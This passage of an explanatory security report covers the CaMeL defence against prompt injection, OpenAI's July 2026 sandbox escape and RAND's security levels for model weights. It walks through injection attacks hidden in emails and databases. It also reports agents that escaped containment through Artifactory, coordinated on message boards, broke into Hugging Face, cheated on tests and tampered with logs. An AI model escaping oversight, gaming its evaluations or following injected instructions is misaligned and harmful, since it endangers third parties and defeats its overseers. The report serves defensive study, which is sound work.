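2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a date or a file name, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planner.
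4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others, so a file name taken from a stranger's email stays marked as the stranger's.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values going into it and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The policy is a piece of ordinary code, so an email can't talk it into anything.

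Willison (2025) welcomed the CaMeL design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after seeing "alarmingly little progress" over two and a half years.

### Sending Bob his file

A user might ask the assistant to "send Bob the file he asked for". Bob emailed the day before to ask for the budget, but the planner's input doesn't include his email, so the planner can't identify the file. It can still write a plan that leaves the file name unspecified.

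| Step in the plan | Value it produces | Label on the value |
|---|---|---|
| Look up Bob in the address book | Bob's address | From the user's contacts; trusted |
| Find Bob's latest email | The text of the email | From Bob; untrusted |
| Ask the model without tools which file Bob wants | A file name | From Bob's email; untrusted |
| Open the file with that name | The contents of the file | Readable by the people the user has shared it with; chosen using Bob's email |
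| Send the contents to Bob's address | A sent message, if the policy allows it | None needed |

Suppose somebody has taken over Bob's account and hidden an instruction in the email to send all the user's files to another address. The model without tools may well follow the instruction, but it can only return a value where the plan expects a file name. The plan has no step that sends anything to the other address, and nothing in the email can add one. The interpreter will probably look for a file with a nonsensical name and stop.

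A more careful attacker would get the model to return the name of the salary spreadsheet. The plan would then run exactly as written and send everyone's salaries to Bob's account. Separating the two models does not prevent this, so the policy in the last step must stop the message. The interpreter blocks it if the spreadsheet's label lists the user and the finance director as the only readers. If the attacker instead asks for last year's budget, which Bob may read, the message goes through. Bob then gets the wrong file, but one he could already open.

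The policy can also block a legitimate request. If the user has never shared the budget with Bob, the label doesn't list him as a reader, so she will have to approve the message or share the file first.

The source of Bob's address also matters. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan has the second model find the address in messages from a chat channel, where an attacker could supply a false one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically, shows that an address taken from untrusted text keeps its untrusted label. A policy can therefore block anything from being sent to that address, but only if the policy's author anticipated this case.

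### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls follow a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the policies apply to every tool call. Without policies, CaMeL guarantees only control-flow integrity.

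The guarantee does not ensure that what the assistant writes is true. If the user asks for a summary of a malicious email, the summary can contain whatever the attacker likes, including a request that the user forward something herself. The guarantee also does not cover malicious text in the user's own request. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so an attacker who persuades the user to paste in some text can get that text to the planner.

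The protection these policies provide depends on who wrote them and how carefully. When an attack alters data instead of adding instructions, CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policies and strict mode, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

Strict mode labels values according to the conditions that led to them, as well as the data copied into them. Suppose a plan sends Bob the word "yes" if a confidential file mentions a merger. The word doesn't come from the file, so a label that follows only copied data would let it through, and Bob would learn about the merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an attacker can also learn private information by seeing refused requests and their contents, but that showing only which tool the system refused is harmless. Tallam and Miller add that the time a plan takes,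 or the number of times it repeats a step, can leak a secret.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to several protected assistants working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three, each running CaMeL without policies. A coordinator could call one assistant that read a database and another that sent notifications. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarising the job applicants, but the testers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator correctly treated the summary as untrusted data, but then included it in its request to the notification assistant. That assistant's planner trusts every request as if a user had typed it, so it added a step that emailed the details to the outside address.

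This is a missed trust boundary, which the diagram in a threat model should reveal. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by giving the assistants separate channels for instructions and data, and by having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, if a hierarchy of two or more such assistants includes a tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data change the plan unless the design prevents it.

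CaMeL is harder to apply to assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can check a command to send an email, but the coordinates of a click don't show what the click will do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had their planner write a large plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in the text-based tests. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a misleading page could still steer it into a branch that suited the attacker.

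### The cost in usefulness and money

AgentDojo, a test that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, measures both security and usefulness. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. An assistant that refused everything would be secure but complete none of the tasks. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks, but the reference they give for this figure leads to an unrelated paper on poisoning, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

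Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a more informative comparison on a version of AgentDojo that divides each setting's tools among several assistants. They used five models and no policies. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, data passed from one assistant to another as an instruction. No attacks succeeded with the separate channels.

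The averages hide large differences between models. With CaMeL, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for GPT-5.5 it was already zero without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that zero as evidence of general resistance, because AgentDojo's attacks do not adapt.

*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks for each defence, supports the warning. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, and a filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero. The new attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time despite the filter, more often than the fixed attacks had without it. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

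CaMeL makes assistants less useful too. On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planner has to write the whole program before it sees what any tool returns, so the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. The completion rate seems to fall less for stronger models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

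The extra model calls also cost money. *CapLite* (2026), which tests small language models, reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, while an undefended assistant used 28,000. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Three less strict defences, DRIFT, IPIGuard and Progent, completed roughly 6 to 12 percentage points more of the tasks under attack than CaMeL did, but they let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks respectively.

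These comparisons all come from researchers with some stake in the results. *CapLite* presents a rival design and reports that it is as useful as CaMeL at less than a fifth of the cost. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote both the multi-assistant and the screen-based studies, although both report serious limits to the approach. The tests also have flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the assistant needs. For example, if an attack replaces the bill the user wants to pay, the assistant cannot complete the task, whatever defence it uses.

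Users can reduce the risk by making their requests more specific. In AutoDojo's banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the assistant's judgement, and 13.9% when the request specified everything. "Send Bob the 2026 budget" is safer than "send Bob the file he asked for", because Bob's email can no longer affect which file the assistant sends.

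### Simpler patterns and human approval

Many assistants don't need all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including three of CaMeL's designers, describe six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise email either |
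| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading any email | Change what a message says, or who receives it if the plan leaves that open |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the email, and the planner handles the result without seeing it | Change the result |
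| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless labels and policies stop it |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Whatever it could before, since this pattern guards against malicious text in the user's prompt |

For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues favour planning in advance or using two models. They expect little loss of usefulness, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on an email's contents. The loss of 21.6 points on AssetOpsBench suggests they were too optimistic, though its tasks weren't email tasks. A fixed plan also can't handle some requests. For example, "Do what Julia's email asks" lets the email determine the actions, which these designs forbid.

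A cruder approach is to decide when a person has to step in. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets an agent do any two of three things in one session without supervision: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. If the agent needs to do all three, a person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable check.

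To send Bob the file he asked for, the assistant has to read his email, open the user's files and send a message. The developer could restrict any of these steps by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, giving it no private data, or having the user approve what it sends. Without the private data, the assistant couldn't send the file, and limiting the senders wouldn't help if somebody had taken over Bob's account. The remaining option is to have the user approve the message before the assistant sends it.

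Meta's rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL, since a developer can check a design against it in a few minutes and doesn't have to label anything. But it doesn't distinguish harmless messages from dangerous ones, so the user has to approve both. Tallam and Miller would instead make the level of approval depend on the action. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check, moving a file to a shared folder would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data were involved, and sending an email would need stronger approval. Asking less often is a sensible aim, since Meta warns that people may approve requests blindly, but Tallam and Miller offer no convincing test of these tiers.

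Even an attentive user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can hide data in a message using invisible characters, and that messages are much harder to check through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer. Labels like CaMeL's could make approval more useful by letting the confirmation screen show that the salary spreadsheet is about to go to Bob, that the user has never shared it with him, and that the file's name came from his email.

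## The July 2026 failure of OpenAI's test environment

CaMeL protects a user from instructions that a stranger has hidden in her email. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the attackers were the company's own models. During internal tests of their hacking ability, the models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were trying to pass the tests by cheating, and nobody had told them to attack anything outside the tests.

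OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026. The report is the company's account of its own failure, but it gives enough detail to reconstruct the threat model behind the environment.

### The threat model behind the sandboxes

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes. Each run had its own container, an isolated space for running programs, with tools such as a command line and Python. The test at the centre of the incident, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find a flaw in software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do. That is a sensible way to run such a test, but it means that everyone else's safety depends mostly on the sandbox.

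The network controls had to address the risks of unauthorised outbound connections, connections to prohibited destinations, and poor visibility of a model's network activity. OpenAI relied mainly on egress control, which limits what data can leave an environment, where it can go and how fast.

Some tasks needed web pages or software packages, which are ready-made code that other programs depend on, so OpenAI could not take the simplest option of cutting every connection. For web pages, it could give a sandbox access to a web cache with centrally enforced rules. For packages, it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial package service. Sandboxes downloaded packages from Artifactory instead of public sites, which reduced direct contact with the outside world and made installation more reliable.

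According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory had its own internet connection to download packages. Many sandboxes shared a credential for it, which turned out to let them upload files as well as download packages. A sandbox that only installs packages doesn't need to upload files, so the design broke the principle of least privilege before any agent exploited a flaw.

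A drawing like the hospital's would show an arrow from every sandbox to Artifactory and another from Artifactory to the internet. OpenAI trusted Artifactory to pass only packages between the sandboxes and the internet. OpenAI (2026) still called this environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement on the incident, on 21 July.

### From the first signs to detection

| Date in 2026 | Event |
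|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent that lacks a file leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others find such notes and add their own |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights over Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
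| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory unavailable. Responders discover the compromise and take the service offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI removes the shared credential from new workloads, blocks the known vulnerable paths, restricts requests and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
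| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own network starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to understand. Responders had already worked out that an ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network, and OpenAI does not explain why the run continued. Perhaps the activity looked like part of the test, since the alert was for a port sweep (a scan for machines and services that respond), which a model in a hacking test might well run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or OpenAI's employees. OpenAI's shorter account does quote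 the models, but the employees' reasoning would be more useful here.

The people in charge of the response on 5 July needed to know about the message board, which one OpenAI team had seen in late May, but OpenAI says its existence was "not apparent" to them. They seem to have treated the outage only as a compromised server that needed repair, when it was also a sign that models were getting out of their tests.

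The repair lasted less than 47 hours. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website through it at 00:06 on 8 July. Over the following days they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and OpenAI did not notice. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

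### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that blocking direct access to the internet would also block indirect access. On 9 July, its outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly from its test machine, but the agent then went through Artifactory. OpenAI's redesign puts two network barriers around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. It is also meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, since the two barriers would not be independent if it could.

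The design also depended on separate runs staying separate. Each run had its own container, but the runs shared a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside study of the incident by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Those agents could build on one another's discoveries, so a threat model based on what a single agent could do in a single run would have badly underestimated what they could do.

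Rebuilding Artifactory deleted the first message board but did not undo what the models had learned. OpenAI had trained the model that drove the attack, an internal research prototype, while the first board and the internet route existed. OpenAI believes that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Within two days of the tests resuming, the prototype's agents set up a new board by a different method. The redesign requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which simulate a whole computer and so share less with the host than containers do. It also removes or restricts shared services. OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights so that nobody could run it somewhere with weaker controls.

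The old threat model also assumed that attackers are human and come from outside, though OpenAI doesn't describe it quite that way. Its list of risks did include unwanted connections by a model, but the controls suited a program that might stray and were too weak against one that would spend days searching for unknown flaws. The closest human equivalent to such a model is an insider with a valid login. OpenAI now advises organisations not to assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

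A threat model should also consider what an attacker is after, and one that listed only thieves and spies would not have predicted this attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the prototype to be persistent and, in these tests, let agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Most agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but some read the test's published paper and code, inferred that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, and kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

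Finally, OpenAI treated fixing known flaws as enough to close the route. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but the agents soon found another flaw. The underlying problem was that the sandboxes could reach a service that could itself reach the internet, and the repairs of 5 and 6 July did not change that. After the breach, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment. It also plans continuous automated red teaming to look for new routes, and faster ways to stop a test when one turns up.

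### Changes made and changes planned

The technical report lists most of the redesign under "Changes made", but OpenAI describes many of the items as work in progress. The table separates the completed changes from those still in progress as of late August 2026. Some details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August.

| Change | Assumption it answers | Reported as in place | Still under way |
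|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent network barriers | Blocking direct access is enough | Separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster for high-risk workloads | Narrowing outbound access across all research clusters |
| Virtual-machine isolation | Separate runs stay separate | A requirement for high-risk or untrusted code | Isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining shared services |
| Stricter rules for high-risk workloads | Attackers are human and outside | A ban on direct and indirect internet access, except through a cached service | Moving paused workloads to the new standard |
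| Tighter access to weights | Separate runs stay separate | Restricted storage for the prototype's weights; no copies in their old locations | New encryption keys for the stored weights |
| Continuous automated red teaming | One fixed flaw closes the route | First assessments by existing teams | Tools that test the environment continuously and with less human direction |
| Rapid shutdown | One fixed flaw closes the route | Power for on-call staff to end an experiment | Company-wide tools to find and halt a type of test; automatic shutdown if nobody responds |

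These are tiered controls, which become stricter as the assessed risk rises. The strictest tier covers all cyber-related work and all work with Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thought might cross its "Critical" capability threshold for hacking. OpenAI also tiers its monitoring, which it requires for any use of Astra with tools, and for training and tests with tools once a model is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident.

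The new monitoring system checks the models' internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Pausing by default may be the most useful change, and it requires no new technology. On 27 June, the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody saw a need to stop it.

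The redesign also slowed research. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

### The second escape and the offline environment

By 20 September, OpenAI had replaced live internet access during frontier training with what it calls an offline world, a stored copy of web material that models can browse and search. The new controls failed that day, when a model found a way out through a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused frontier training again.

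During the pause, OpenAI used teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, to attack its research environments. It published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found a hidden way for supposedly isolated agents to communicate through a shared processor. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and the agents gained limited internet access through flaws they found in almost all of these services.

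The red teaming worked as intended, since OpenAI found the flaws before a model in training used them. But virtual machines and network restrictions, two main parts of the August redesign, both still had flaws in late September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says its agents did not discover an easy way onto the internet that would also have escaped its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or routes that would set off an alarm.

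OpenAI says it patched or reported the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed frontier training on 1 October. It has set aside computing power for continuous red teaming, which was only a plan in August. It now uses the results in its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run or test is safe enough to go ahead.

The offline environment also casts doubt on the original design's premise that some workloads needed a live connection. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI now says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation". If a stored copy of the web is good enough, the earlier access was partly a convenience. Engadget also notes that OpenAI has not explained which improvements would justify restoring wider access. In November, OpenAI still listed sandboxing as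 its protection for the research stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### The claim about production safeguards

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the July activity as unsafe. If so, the incident reveals little about the danger to customers. OpenAI offers three pieces of evidence, all of which it gathered itself after the incident.

The first concerns the filters for dangerous cyber requests, which OpenAI says would have flagged the models' high-risk answers on ExploitGym. This is believable, but ExploitGym's tasks require working attacks on software, so the filters might flag just as many answers from a model that stays inside the sandbox and completes the tasks as intended. The result doesn't show that the filters can recognise an escape.

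OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of these attacks could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI attributes a similar fall to ChatGPT's software, so it isn't clear which product it tested. It also doesn't give the original rate or the number of attempts. A hundredfold reduction would be impressive, but a small rate can still matter when there are many agents. If all 1,200 agents on the message board would otherwise have attacked, about 12 still would. In July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

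The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's test of auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on records of real actions from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record tested. But OpenAI doesn't report how many records it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless work, and the models in the records had no reviewer to work around. Shi and colleagues' experiments with Gemini showed that a defence can look much better when the attacks weren't designed to get past it.

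OpenAI makes a related claim that its new internal monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim is more relevant to the test environment, where the product filters have to stay off. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour in the July records. If the deployed system benefited from that work, its success on the same records is weak evidence that it would catch something new. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and OpenAI had already had one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

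### Independent assessment

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings, but the fullest independent account is METR's. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Greenblatt reports that the agents took less than four hours to develop a universal way to cheat on ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI acknowledges such attempts but says that none it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This matters for the redesign because monitoring and rapid shutdown both depend on records that the models cannot alter.

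However, the investigation examined the agents, not the security of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Redwood Research's version of the report (2026), it covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May, the detection on 19 July and the entire redesign.

METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months. It wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The red-team results that OpenAI published in October do not establish whether its countermeasures would do so, since OpenAI chose the targets, supplied the attacking models and decided when the environment was safe enough to use again.

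## RAND's five security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the strongest attacker that a system could plausibly keep out. A shared scale of this kind would let outsiders judge for themselves whether an AI developer's defences are good enough, though this one covers only the model weights.

RAND focused on the weights because they hold the results of the money, data and research that went into a model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also escape the developer's filters and monitoring. Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because a leading model's weights take up terabytes and few people need to read them directly.

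The scale covers only theft, copying and imitation. It leaves out poisoned training data and most prompt injection, so a developer could in principle reach SL5 and still offer an email assistant that follows instructions in emails from strangers.

### From 38 attack vectors to five levels

RAND's threat model starts with 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories and range from stealing passwords to bribery, burglary and a military takeover of the data centre. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and searched for real cases. They kept a vector if they found a real case, if most experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts knew of attacks that had never become public. Some vectors use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives an attacker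 remote control of a computer.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill, numbers, time and money. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can. The experts estimated how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They were asked to imagine a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, and to count it as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights.

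These scores help determine the security level at which a control first appears. A defence against a vector starts at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. If the experts gave the three weakest classes a 1 for reading secrets from a machine's electromagnetic emissions and the fourth class a 3, protection would start at SL4, which is where RAND put it. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the other two. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of them.

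| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources | Controls that first appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access only for relevant staff; a log of who opened the weights; a second login step |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers; hardware keys for sensitive access; testing by an outside firm |
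| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | No direct reading of the weights; two people to approve sensitive code; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; a delay before code changes take effect; four independent layers |
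| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; nobody works with the system alone; eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

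### A dishonest employee at each level

At SL1, an AI company gives access to the weights only to the groups of staff who need it, but it trusts them to keep sensitive files on company machines. An engineer in one of those groups who wanted to sell the weights could copy them, and the log would show afterwards that she had opened them.

SL2 makes the weights harder to copy. They stay on servers, employees have to confirm their identity with a hardware key, and the company keeps logs that nobody can edit and searches its network for stray copies. The whole development team can still have access. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but warns that they are one of the biggest risks at that level.

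At SL3, an employee planning to steal the weights can no longer read them directly and has to use an interface that, for example, returns only the model's answers. At most 20 people can make copies, and each copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. The company screens staff with access every six months. It also gives an outside red team an employee's login and asks it to try to steal the weights. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest.

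When researchers need to run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests limiting how much data can come out, for example to 1 GB a month for each researcher, with at most 50 accounts. A single dishonest engineer would then need about 83 years to take a 1 TB model, and an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. But RAND also advises designers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a compressed or partial copy may work well enough. That would cut the 20 months to two. RAND's other suggestion, to keep total output below 1% of the weights' size per year, would allow each of the 50 researchers only about 17 MB a month.

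At SL4, the engineer may be working for an intelligence agency, perhaps without knowing it. RAND points out that a recruiter can pretend to be anyone. To an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive, the recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness. Agencies can also train candidates and get them hired. The company therefore relies less on software and trust. Cables with limited bandwidth can cap how fast data leaves. Changes to the interface's code wait at least 24 hours, so the engineer can't use a colleague's computer to approve her own change overnight. Two people together still need further approval to get to the machines.

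At SL5, an employee can't work with the system alone. Outside production use, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, and any device that carries data out can hold at most 1% of the weights. The company also gives key staff bodyguards and counterintelligence support, because threats can make an honest employee act dishonestly.

### Why the weakest route sets the level

Each level includes all the controls from the levels below it, because stronger attackers also use simple methods. An intelligence agency with a stock of secret software flaws will still send a phishing email if that works.

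Extra strength on one route doesn't make up for weakness on another. If L₁ to L₃₈ are the levels of protection against the 38 vectors, the level of the whole system is roughly

L = min(L₁, L₂, …, L₃₈).

A company with SL4 network defences and SL2 controls on its staff is therefore at about SL2. This is a simplification, since a real attack usually combines several vectors, but the weakest area still limits overall security. RAND gives the example of Target, an American retailer, where thieves got in through the heating and air-conditioning system and took the financial details of 110 million customers. Similarly, an attacker could bypass a company's other defences by stealing a forgotten copy of the weights from a badly guarded server.

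Each independent layer of defence on the same route adds protection. RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after all the others had failed. Testers attack each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the system. SL4 also includes a test in which software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact an outside address, so that staff can find a gap before an attacker does. This test would have suited OpenAI's environment before July.

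### Know-how is harder to confine than a file

In July 2026, RAND extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or more efficient. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) lists 44 attack vectors. It describes 38 as inherited from the earlier report, though the two lists don't match exactly. For example, the new list omits password cracking and adds seduction. The six vectors described as new include coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees.

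Many controls on weights work because the file is large. One of RAND's examples for SL3 limits output to 400 KB an hour. At that rate, a 1 TB model would take about 285 years to leak, while a one-page description of a new training method, at about 2 KB, would take 18 seconds. An engineer could also remember the method. SL2 keeps weights off laptops, but a company can't confine its researchers' ideas to servers. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

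A thief who lacks computing power and engineers gains less from a stolen technique than from stolen weights, but a thief who has both can use the technique to improve every later model.

The five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the same five classes of attacker and add to the controls on weights. Their main method is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. Even an in-house assistant may reveal one team's work to another if it can read all the company's code. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, and the controls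 include travel restrictions and living quarters on site.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. A company could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

### How reliable the scale is

The levels rest on expert judgement. The experts agreed largely on SL1 and SL2 and least on SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most against states. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The published feasibility scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores also assume a target with basic defences. A company can use them to identify which attacks it needs to prepare for, but not to judge whether the SL3 controls would stop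 a criminal gang. Neither report describes building a system to one of the levels and attacking it.

RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, because the public never hears about most attacks by states. The attacker classes may also be out of date, since they are based on the people and money behind an attack, and the attack on Hugging Face needed no human attackers. An amateur with $1,000 and a capable model may now belong in a higher class than RAND assumed in 2024.

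There is no agreed method for certifying that a system meets a level. RAND describes its lists of controls as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and calls it difficult, even controversial, to judge whether a real system meets them. Some parts are easier to check because SL3 and SL4 draw on existing US government standards. But two companies could both claim SL3 after leaving out different controls, and an outsider would struggle to tell which claim was wrong.

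The controls also slow research. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings needs full access to the weights, so it breaks the SL3 rules. Some experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Their estimates of the cost of the strictest measures varied widely. The 2026 study is better evidence about attacks than about lost research time, because only one of its 20 experts specialized in AI research.

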